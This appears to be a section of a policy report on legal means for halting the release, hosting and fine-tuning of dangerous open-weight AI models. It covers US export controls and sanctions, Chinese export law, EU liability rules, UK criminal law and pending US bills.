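The administration was slow to carry out its threats. Before Kimi K3 appeared, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had still not listed any open-weight developer over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile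 strengthened its defences, which it said had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of model reasoning that outsiders could extract. Sacks suggested that such measures made government action less urgent.

On 16 November BIS issued the main new rule, which restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule might slow the training of later Chinese models, but it does not affect weights that are already online. President Trump left for Asia the day BIS issued the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. Penalising a Chinese developer during a pause would also risk harming relations with China.

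### Penalties on the developer

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send items covered by US export rules without a licence. Downloading a model's weights sends nothing to its developer. BIS listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, yet Hugging Face could still run GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) therefore overstates the legal effect of a listing when it says one would effectively stop American companies from using a laboratory's models without a licence. A listing can make it harder for a company to get American chips and software, and cautious customers may avoid its products, but the company can keep publishing models.

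Sanctions go further. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat, freeze a company's American assets and ban Americans from dealing with it. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay for its hosted service or invest in it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer, and sanctions would also bar Americans from negotiating one with Moonshot. But a company using a model under a permissive licence needs no such agreement.

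The act's exception covers imports and exports of informational materials in any format, such as publications, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because people used the app to exchange videos and other expressive material. The Treasury has long read the exception as covering only finished works, which would exclude a contract to develop a custom model. Published weights are finished works, but it is uncertain whether they are informational, for much the same reasons that it is uncertain whether they are speech.

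American users of a sanctioned developer's model could also argue that the copies on their machines are not the developer's property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain self-running cryptocurrency programs, which nobody could own or change, because they were not a foreign person's property. A model's developer likewise has no control over copies on other people's machines. The comparison is imperfect, since the developer may still hold copyright in the model or other rights under its licence.

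### Restrictions on American users

The Commerce Department's authority over foreign technology in US supply chains fits the problem better. Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, lets the department prohibit transactions that pose an unacceptable security risk and involve information technology from companies tied to a "foreign adversary", such as China. "Transaction" includes use, so the department could bar American businesses from building products on specified Chinese models, even when no money changes hands.

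In 2024 the department used this authority to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, along with updates for existing customers. It did not penalise people who kept using copies they already had. The department justified the ban partly by citing the software's deep access to customers' computers and its continuing connection to the company. Weights running on a private machine need no such connection, so the department would have to argue that the weights themselves are dangerous. There is some evidence for this. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was.

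The executive order relies on the same emergency powers act as sanctions, so the exception for informational materials also applies to it. The order requires a link to a foreign adversary, so the department could not use it against an equally dangerous model published by a French company.

Procurement bans avoid most of these legal problems, because the government can largely choose what it buys. Zhou describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would keep Chinese models and software built on them out of federal systems. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

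The derivative clause would cover fine-tuned versions however little computation the fine-tuning took, unlike the EU's one-third rule. But it would restrict only the Defense Department's use. The fine-tuner could still publish the model and sell it to everyone else, and a contractor might not know where a renamed model came from.

Congress could go much further with a statute like the one the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025. That law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the law was meant to keep the Chinese government from collecting data on 170 million American users, not to suppress what they said. The exception for informational materials limits only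 the president's powers, so it did not apply to an act of Congress.

Chinese models would be a harder case than TikTok in two ways. A model on a private server sends no data to China, so Congress would need a different justification, such as the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. TikTok could also have stayed available under a new owner, whereas a sale of Moonshot would not affect weights that people had already downloaded, so a court would be reviewing something closer to a complete ban. The government's best argument would again be that it was targeting what the weights do. The Court called its TikTok ruling narrow and gave considerable weight to Congress's long investigation of the company. Congress would struggle to compile a comparable record after a pause had begun.

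### Whom these measures would stop

Suppose the United States declares a pause on 1 March, and on 10 March a Chinese company posts a model with the dangerous capability. The US government could sanction the company and forbid American businesses to use the model. Large American companies would obey, but a criminal abroad could still download the weights from a Chinese hosting site and use them to attack an American hospital, and the hospital's security staff could not lawfully use the same model to analyse the attack. This is Amodei's objection to a ban, and the Hugging Face break-in strengthens it. Exemptions for security work would help if officials had written them in advance.

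The European Commission can ask Chinese providers to withdraw a model. But if Moonshot had no European assets, it could ignore both the request and any fine, and the weights would remain available elsewhere.

### The House chairs' report and the safe-harbor proposal

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation that covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor coding tool. They found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative.

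The chairmen compare these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. They think models will be harder to remove because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October in which the attacker, according to public reports, used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

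Their recommendations include building American alternatives, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing threat information and penalising illicit distillation. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, by The Record (2026), reports that they also want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Dependence on China worries the chairmen at least as much as dangerous capabilities do, so much of their programme would not help with a pause. An inventory of the models in use would help, because officials would know which power companies and banks to warn if a widely used model turned out to be dangerous, wherever it came from.

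In October, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed giving American laboratories a "safe harbor" from antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Each open-weight model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. Competition among hosts would push the price of running these models towards the cost of computing, which would give developers a reason to stop choosing Chinese ones.

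This could help with a pause because antitrust law is an obstacle to the pact among developers that Alaga and Schuett described. But a regular schedule would also create pressure to publish during a pause. The risk evaluation would partly solve that problem if a dangerous finding at one laboratory automatically suspended approvals for comparable models. Chinese laboratories would remain outside the arrangement, although they might attract fewer American users.

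### What Chinese law could stop

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) states that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That claim is too strong for weights on American servers, but roughly right for weights that a Chinese company has published. The Chinese government has much more control because the developers, their staff and their unreleased weights are mostly in China.

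China's generative-AI rules, in force since August 2023, mainly govern services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must prevent prohibited content, and many must pass a security assessment. The rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering such a service, so they do not readily apply to a company that only posts weights on a foreign site.

The Export Control Law of 2020 fits better because it covers technology and services as well as goods, and lets the government impose temporary controls, for up to two years, on items not yet on its control list. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, officials could in principle use this power within days of a dangerous finding.

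China also keeps a separate catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and require a licence for other important models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) likewise identifies the highest-ranked models as a target. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

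The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release. Like the exclusion for published technology in US export rules, this does not make clear whether a company needs a licence for the first upload. But the ministry also promised simplified licences for open-source exports, which would make little sense if publication never needed a licence. The draft most likely means that a company would need a licence to publish a restricted model for the first time, but nobody would need one to share the weights afterwards.

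The draft also does not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, so a Chinese company could keep selling access to a hosted model abroad while the government withheld permission to publish its weights. This is roughly the reverse of the US approach in June and suits a pause on open weights better. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

### Whether Beijing would use these powers

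Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank. Cheung and Wang report that the legal scholar Chen Bing has proposed letting developers release basic models after a filing and subjecting frontier models to security assessment and export controls. Under Chen's proposal, models bearing on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publication of any model whose weights could be used to find system vulnerabilities or work out how to make chemical or biological weapons. Neither proposal is law, but Huang's resembles the capability limit that a pause would need.

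Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance development and security, despite official support for openness. Xi said in a July speech that countries should encourage "open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision to accept the risks. Webster points out that the phrase dates from a 2017 plan, before today's language models, and that Xi also called for security and control. The 2023 generative-AI rules likewise require equal emphasis on development and security.

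Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, so it presumably considered the risks of Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change that judgment, because the state already monitors its internet closely and running the best models takes expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it. If so, a finding that a model can break into well-defended networks is the kind of evidence most likely to persuade Beijing, particularly if Chinese officials can check it themselves.

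Beijing also has reasons to want the releases to continue. Cheung and Wang explain that publishing weights helps Chinese laboratories make up for a shortage of computing power, since developers around the world improve the models and domestic chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Chinese officials might suspect that a pause proposed by Washington was meant to preserve the American lead.

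In September, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. An American official could use that channel to pass on a laboratory's finding before a comparable Chinese model is released. Neither government would have to act on the warning, but if it came in time it could achieve more than sanctions imposed after the weights were online.

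### Countries that depend on open models

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also affect countries that had no part in it. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build frontier models, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year. Singapore's national AI programme and Rio de Janeiro's city government each built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) warned that the spread of Chinese open-weight models might change which countries rely on which others for technology.

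CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* appeared in October, soon after Beijing published its draft controls. It treats the controls as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights, and considers what this would mean for "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to use AI without leaving control to a foreign power. Many countries turned to open weights to gain that independence, but they have less of it than it seemed if Beijing can stop the next release.

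Lawfare compares the situation with Ethiopia's use of Chinese telecoms equipment. Ethiopia took years to regain bargaining power over its supplier, and did so only with the help of another Chinese company. The comparison only partly fits open weights. If a country's relations with China collapsed, it would lose access to new versions, but it could keep running a model it had already downloaded if it had the chips.

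That loss could be serious during a pause over cyberattacks. A bank without access to a restricted model such as Mythos Preview might be relying on the next open-weight model to find its own vulnerabilities. The governments of these countries could also refuse to remove copies hosted on their territory. They would be more likely to cooperate with a pause agreed between the two powers if it gave their defenders supervised access to the leading models.

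## Reaching fine-tuners through intermediaries, licences and criminal law, 2024 to 2026

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop new releases, people in many countries would still hold the weights already published. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that the American measures under discussion act on transactions, services or distribution channels, and that none stops someone from downloading a public file. To reach that person, a regulator would have to go through the companies that host models or rent out chips, rely on licences and lawsuits, or make the conduct a crime.

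### Hosting sites

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, argued for hosting bans in Tech Policy Press in August 2026. He wrote that mandatory safety reviews can't be enforced unless the government can ban a model that fails. He considered such a ban workable because users must either get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He accepted that some criminals would still get the weights, just as some still get guns where guns are illegal, but he expected ordinary companies to avoid a banned model as they avoid the dark web.

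MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights are "shared globally in minutes". That is about right for a model with 70 billion parameters, which at two bytes per parameter is a 140-gigabyte file and takes 19 minutes to download at a gigabit per second. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes over an hour at that speed and 11 hours on a home connection a tenth as fast. But one person with a fast connection is enough to put a copy somewhere else. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on BitTorrent, which Meta's copyright complaints could not undo.

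MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies and Peng about determined individuals. During a pause, though, a fine-tuner who already has the weights needs a hosting site only to publish the result. A hosting ban would do little to stop fine-tuning, but it could limit how far a dangerous modified version spreads. Speed would matter a lot. In June 2022 Hugging Face voluntarily blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive message board, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times.

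*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. For a hosting site, much of the difficulty would be recognising which files to remove. Sites can find exact copies of a banned file by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. But compressing the file, or changing just one of the model's billions of numbers, produces a completely different fingerprint. A site could compare the numbers themselves, since fine-tuning usually changes most of them only slightly. That takes more computing, and someone would have to decide how closely a model must match a banned one to be removed.

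Many fine-tuners publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that users apply to their own copy of the original model. An adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model might contain 200 million numbers and take up 400 megabytes, about 0.3% of the full model's size. A ban that named only the original model would not cover adapters.

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers also raise the question of digital sovereignty. An American order to Hugging Face would affect a company in Kenya as much as one in Texas, although the Kenyan company had no say in it. MacCarthy concedes that sites and users outside the United States are hard to reach under American law. He proposes cooperating with China and making safety compliance a condition of access to the American market, which would give foreign developers a reason to cooperate.

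No American statute gives officials a general power to order weights off a hosting site. The supply-chain powers described in the previous section apply only to technology linked to a foreign adversary. Copyright law encourages sites to remove infringing files after a complaint, but it is of little use when the owner has already given everyone permission to copy. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects sites from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from federal criminal law, so Congress could make it a crime to host a banned model, subject to the First Amendment. Congress has already set a removal deadline in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. The Act does not cover the models that make the images.

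In the meantime officials could ask Hugging Face to cooperate, and in an emergency it might well agree. They would have to be careful about threats, because the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech. The legality of a threat would again depend partly on whether weights are speech.

The EU has better legal tools for removing content, but no law that makes dangerous weights illegal. Under its Digital Services Act, a hosting site that learns of illegal content must act quickly or lose its immunity, and national authorities can send it removal orders. A model that is good at hacking is not illegal content unless another law makes it illegal. The act also lets the Commission require very large platforms to take emergency measures for up to three months during a serious threat to public security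 or health. This emergency power applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a specialist site for model files may well have fewer.

### Cloud companies

People who fine-tune large models usually rent the chips, so a regulator can also approach the cloud company that supplies them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had 15 days from the transaction, or from learning about it, to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the department restrict or cut off access for particular customers or countries.

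The government would have learned very little about fine-tuners from the proposal, which did not cover American customers. For the training reports, Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which would need about 100,000 H100 chips. The 1-billion-token job described in the section on European guidance takes eight chips and about 30 hours, so even with a lower threshold, a report might arrive two weeks after the job had finished.

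The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended. President Trump then revoked the order behind the training reports. The identity checks rest on a separate order, which he had signed in January 2021, so the department could still finalise that part of the rule, though it does not appear to have done so.

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 is in force, but its purpose is different. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS measures computing power in total processing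 performance (TPP), and the threshold is 12 million. For a single chip:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The threshold appears to apply to all such customers of a data centre combined. BIS also adds up data centres that work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. A later change of use counts too. Data centres that were already over the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November.

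Whether the rule covers a customer depends on where the customer is based, not on what it trains. A Chinese company that uses 1,000 chips in Malaysia to improve a translation model is covered, while a German one that uses the same chips to build a hacking model is not. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so it also seems to exclude chips that never leave the United States. It also formally deleted the control-list entry for model weights, which settles lawyers' disagreement over whether the diffusion rule's controls on closed weights still existed.

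No cloud rule applies to most fine-tuners in the United States today, and the EU AI Act has no equivalent. California's SB 1047 would have required checks on customers of large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it.

Stout thinks that companies selling access to a model are often best placed to prevent abuse, because they see new accounts, payments, attempts to hide a user's location and patterns of questions long before a regulator does. This argument holds up well for companies that host models, but a company that only rents out chips sees much less. It knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and it may be able to guess that they are training a model. It normally can't tell whether the training data consists of medical records or working cyberattacks, and a hospital training a model on patient records would object if it looked.

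### Whether a developer can take back permission

A developer who regretted a release might try to withdraw the licence. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone with a copy use, change and redistribute the model and does not mention revocation. Some American lawyers argue that a developer can revoke a free licence with no promise that it will last. However, a court would probably protect people who had already built on the model, and a developer that sued its own users would have trouble persuading anyone to adopt its next release.

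Meta's Llama licences leave Meta more control. It can end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then stop using the model and delete it. The terms prohibit creating malicious code and helping to make weapons, among other things. Meta could therefore act against a fine-tuner who sold a version built for hacking, if it could identify them, but not against one who had followed the terms just because another laboratory had reported a dangerous finding.

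In August 2024 the developer Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, by deleting the model's Hugging Face page. Other people soon posted copies, which the licence allowed.

A future licence could include a pause clause requiring everyone to stop fine-tuning once a government declared a pause. Large companies would probably comply, because their lawyers review licence terms. But the clause would not apply to models already released under other terms, and the developer might lose its open-source exemption in Europe by including it. The clause might also be hard to enforce against people who got the weights from a third party. They have no contract with the developer, so the developer would have to rely on copyright. American copyright law requires a human author, and it is unclear whether it covers model weights, which are set by an automatic process.

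### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They still have to prove that the software was defective, that they were harmed and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume some of these points in difficult cases.

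Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, takes on the manufacturer's liability. If product-safety law does not define a substantial modification for that kind of product, the directive treats a change as substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or makes an existing one worse. The test sets no minimum amount of computation, so a fine-tuner far below the AI Act's one-third threshold could be liable as a manufacturer.

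If a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells it as an assistant that manages home computers, and the assistant deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim against the start-up for the cost of recovering them. The start-up can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part of the product it had not changed. The family might then claim against the original developer, unless the developer had supplied the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity.

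The directive would do much less about the harms that would prompt a pause. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital whose network went down could not, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses. An injured patient could claim in principle, but would have to argue that a hacking model was defective even though it had done what its maker intended. The directive does not apply to a hobbyist who gives away a modified model. It is also unclear whether it covers model weights released on their own. Its introductory notes exclude "the mere source code of software" as information, and a court might treat weights the same way.

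The directive's main limitation is that it imposes liability only after damage has occurred. The prospect of liability may encourage a business to test a modified model before selling it, but nobody can use the directive to order a fine-tuner to stop during a pause. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, deals with the original developer's liability for fine-tuned versions.

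### Making a kind of model illegal

Criminal law can apply to someone who holds a file at home and deals with no company. The clearest example is section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers weights, adapters and hosted models. The maximum sentence is five years.

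According to the Home Office's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), AI-generated child sexual abuse images were already illegal, but the models fine-tuned to make them were not. Offenders train an ordinary image model on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found a web page linking to models made to depict 128 named victims.

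Under the act, someone charged with possessing or supplying such a model has a defence if they prove that they neither knew what it was nor had reason to suspect it. A hosting site commits no offence if it did not know what a user had posted and removed it promptly on finding out. This gives sites a reason to act on reports, but not to search for the models. The act also provides defences for preventing or investigating crime, and ministers can let approved organisations hold the models for testing.

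The offence may not be in force yet. The act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers decide when most of it takes effect, and the official text still marked section 72 as prospective on 25 August. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, also says that only some of the act applies so far. Section 72 is easily confused with the separate offences on tools that make fake intimate images, for which the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced police guidance in October.

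Section 72 covers only models made or adapted to produce abuse images, so a general image model that could produce them is not covered. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. This distinction works because nobody has a legitimate commercial use for a model built to make such images. The same distinction is much harder to draw for hacking, since security staff attack their own networks to find flaws.

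British law already has an offence that could cover some fine-tuning. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a program or data intending that someone use it for hacking, or to supply it believing that this is likely. The maximum sentence is two years. A fine-tuner who sold a model to a criminal gang could be guilty. One who removed a model's refusals out of curiosity and kept the result probably would not be, because the prosecution would have to prove that they intended it to be used for hacking.

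A pause law could avoid the problem of intent by banning possession of any model that scores above a set level on a hacking test. Prosecutors would find that easier to prove, but it would criminalise security researchers and people who did not know how their model would score. The law would need something like the British testing defence, ready before the pause began. An American version would also face a constitutional problem. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed bans on possessing child abuse images because of the harm to the children in them. If weights are speech, a court would have to decide whether possessing a hacking model is closer to *Stanley* or to *Osborne*.

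### A firm, a start-up and a hobbyist

Three fine-tuners downloaded open weights before a pause began, and each now wants to train a model on examples of cyberattacks. The figures below assume rented H100 chips that run at half their peak speed and cost $2.50 an hour, and a home graphics card that performs 50 trillion operations a second.

| | Firm | Start-up | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,000 rented chips | 8 rented chips | 1 home graphics card |
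| Model's parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 3 trillion | 1 billion | 200,000 |
| FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 9.6 × 10^15 |
| Time | 30 days | 30 hours | 3 minutes |
| Rental cost | $1.8 million | $600 | None |
| Share of the November rule's threshold | 132% | 1% | Not applicable |

The firm is the easiest to stop. Its cloud provider knows its name and could switch off its chips within hours of an order. The job lasts a month, so even an order that took two weeks to arrive would interrupt it halfway. Moving work that needs 1,000 chips to another country would take time, and buying that many chips would cost tens of millions of dollars. But if the firm is American and uses an American data centre, no current law gives anyone the power to order the shutdown. If it is Chinese and uses a data centre in Malaysia, the November rule may already deny it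 the chips, whatever it wants to train.

The start-up's job looks like thousands of other small jobs on the same cloud. The cloud provider could stop it only by suspending everyone who uses eight chips, including the hospital, or by examining customers' data. A pause law could instead require customers to certify that they are not training models to carry out cyberattacks, with penalties for lying. Most start-ups would tell the truth, since their founders have investors and fear prison. A dishonest one could finish training over a weekend. After that, the best chance to limit the damage would come when it tried to publish or sell the model, because it would then need a hosting site or customers.

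The hobbyist rents nothing and may never post the result, so only a criminal law would apply. The police would usually have no reason to search the house unless the hobbyist boasted about the model or used it in an attack. Hardware does limit the hobbyist. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device while others need specialised machines. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and a good home graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. The models closest to the frontier are therefore mostly too large for home hardware, though small models keep improving. A hobbyist who wanted to fine-tune something bigger could also pay $600 and use the start-up's method.

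## Federal review and the bills to block or halt models, June to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, American policy focused on companies that release new models. The Trump administration built a review system without new legislation, while members of Congress wrote bills that would let officials block a release or shut down a model.

### Review by executive order

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, in June 2026, and the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the White House had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments.

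A voluntary framework can work like a licensing system if companies are afraid to refuse. In June, the Commerce Department had shown with its export-control letter to Anthropic that it could take a company's best products offline in an evening. A laboratory that declined a test or ignored a request to delay would have to consider that it might receive a similar letter.

The framework reportedly excluded open-weight models, although PYMNTS reported that it might extend to them. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy than as safety policy. The administration wants American companies to publish more models, but open-weight releases most need safety testing because nobody can undo them.

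In October the White House unveiled the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A White House task force cannot fine a company without a law authorizing it to, so this deadline too seems to depend on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

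The auditors could still be useful in a pause. If one laboratory reported a dangerous capability, officials would need to know quickly which other laboratories' models had it, and an auditor who already knew a company's models could probably tell them sooner than a new auditor could.

### A pause by request

Suppose Lab A reports on a Monday that its model can break into well-defended networks unaided. Officials could call every comparable American lab that afternoon and ask each to hold its releases for 30 days. Most would probably agree. Another developer limited a launch in June at the government's request, and few companies would want to publish a dangerous model a week after an official warning.

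Separate government requests to each company would also carry less antitrust risk than a pact among developers, because the companies would not need to agree on anything with their competitors. The risk would increase if they then met to agree on how long to wait.

The published exclusion makes the government's threat weaker than it looks for open weights, though Lab B would probably wait anyway, for the reasons in the section on export controls. But a pause by request relies on every developer being cautious, and a developer that needed the publicity of a release might not be.

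The length of the pause would be another weakness. The export restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, while AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Companies might accept a few weeks of lost business on the basis of a phone call, but a halt of several months would give them much more reason to sue and give judges time to rule.

Chinese laboratories would not get the call, unless Beijing agreed to pass on the message, and neither would fine-tuners.

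### What the Defense Production Act adds

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It is a possible source of authority for a pause, though most of its powers are meant to support production. The president can make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work and can allocate materials, services and facilities. An order giving the government priority on a laboratory's chips might slow the laboratory's own training, but only as a side effect.

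The act is poorly suited to banning the publication of weights. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and weights are hard to call scarce when anyone can copy them for almost nothing. A court would probably also ask why Congress had said nothing about stopping publication. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure, even though he argued that a strike would endanger the troops.

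Two other powers in the act are more useful. The first lets the government demand information. The Biden administration used it to require reports on training runs and safety tests under Executive Order 14110. A new executive order could bring those reports back, which would help officials find the laboratories with comparable models. The second lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying those agreements out. This could cover the pact that Alaga and Schuett described.

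Officials would have to prepare such an agreement well in advance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency finalised one for medical supplies in August 2020, about five months after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. That is roughly as long as the open-weight lag. An agreement would bind only the companies that joined. Most of the act's other powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

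The Defense Production Act could make a pause by request better informed and legally safer for the companies, but it would not give the government a clear power to stop a developer that refused.

### Four bills compared

By 5 December, Congress had four proposals that would create that power in some form. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would give its powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

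In the table, a dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who is covered | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
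| What triggers action | A serious incident outside testing | A dangerous model | Any release, since each needs approval | An unacceptably dangerous model, or an emergency |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator | Commerce Secretary |
| One company or all | One company per order | Model by model | Approval rule for all, applied model by model | Model by model, plus possible limits on companies' pace |
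| Publishing weights | No direct rule, but a shutdown duty that is hard to meet afterwards | Government could block a dangerous release | Approval before release | Government tests before deployment and can block release |
| Fine-tuned versions | No separate rule | — | — | — |
| Takes effect | Order power on enactment, with rules due within 90 days | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
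| Status | Introduced 23 July | Revised version released in November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft released 2 December |

Under all of these, officials would have to decide about each company or model, so one developer's finding would not automatically halt a whole industry. Some of the bills would, however, make it much easier to reach the same decision about many models on the same day.

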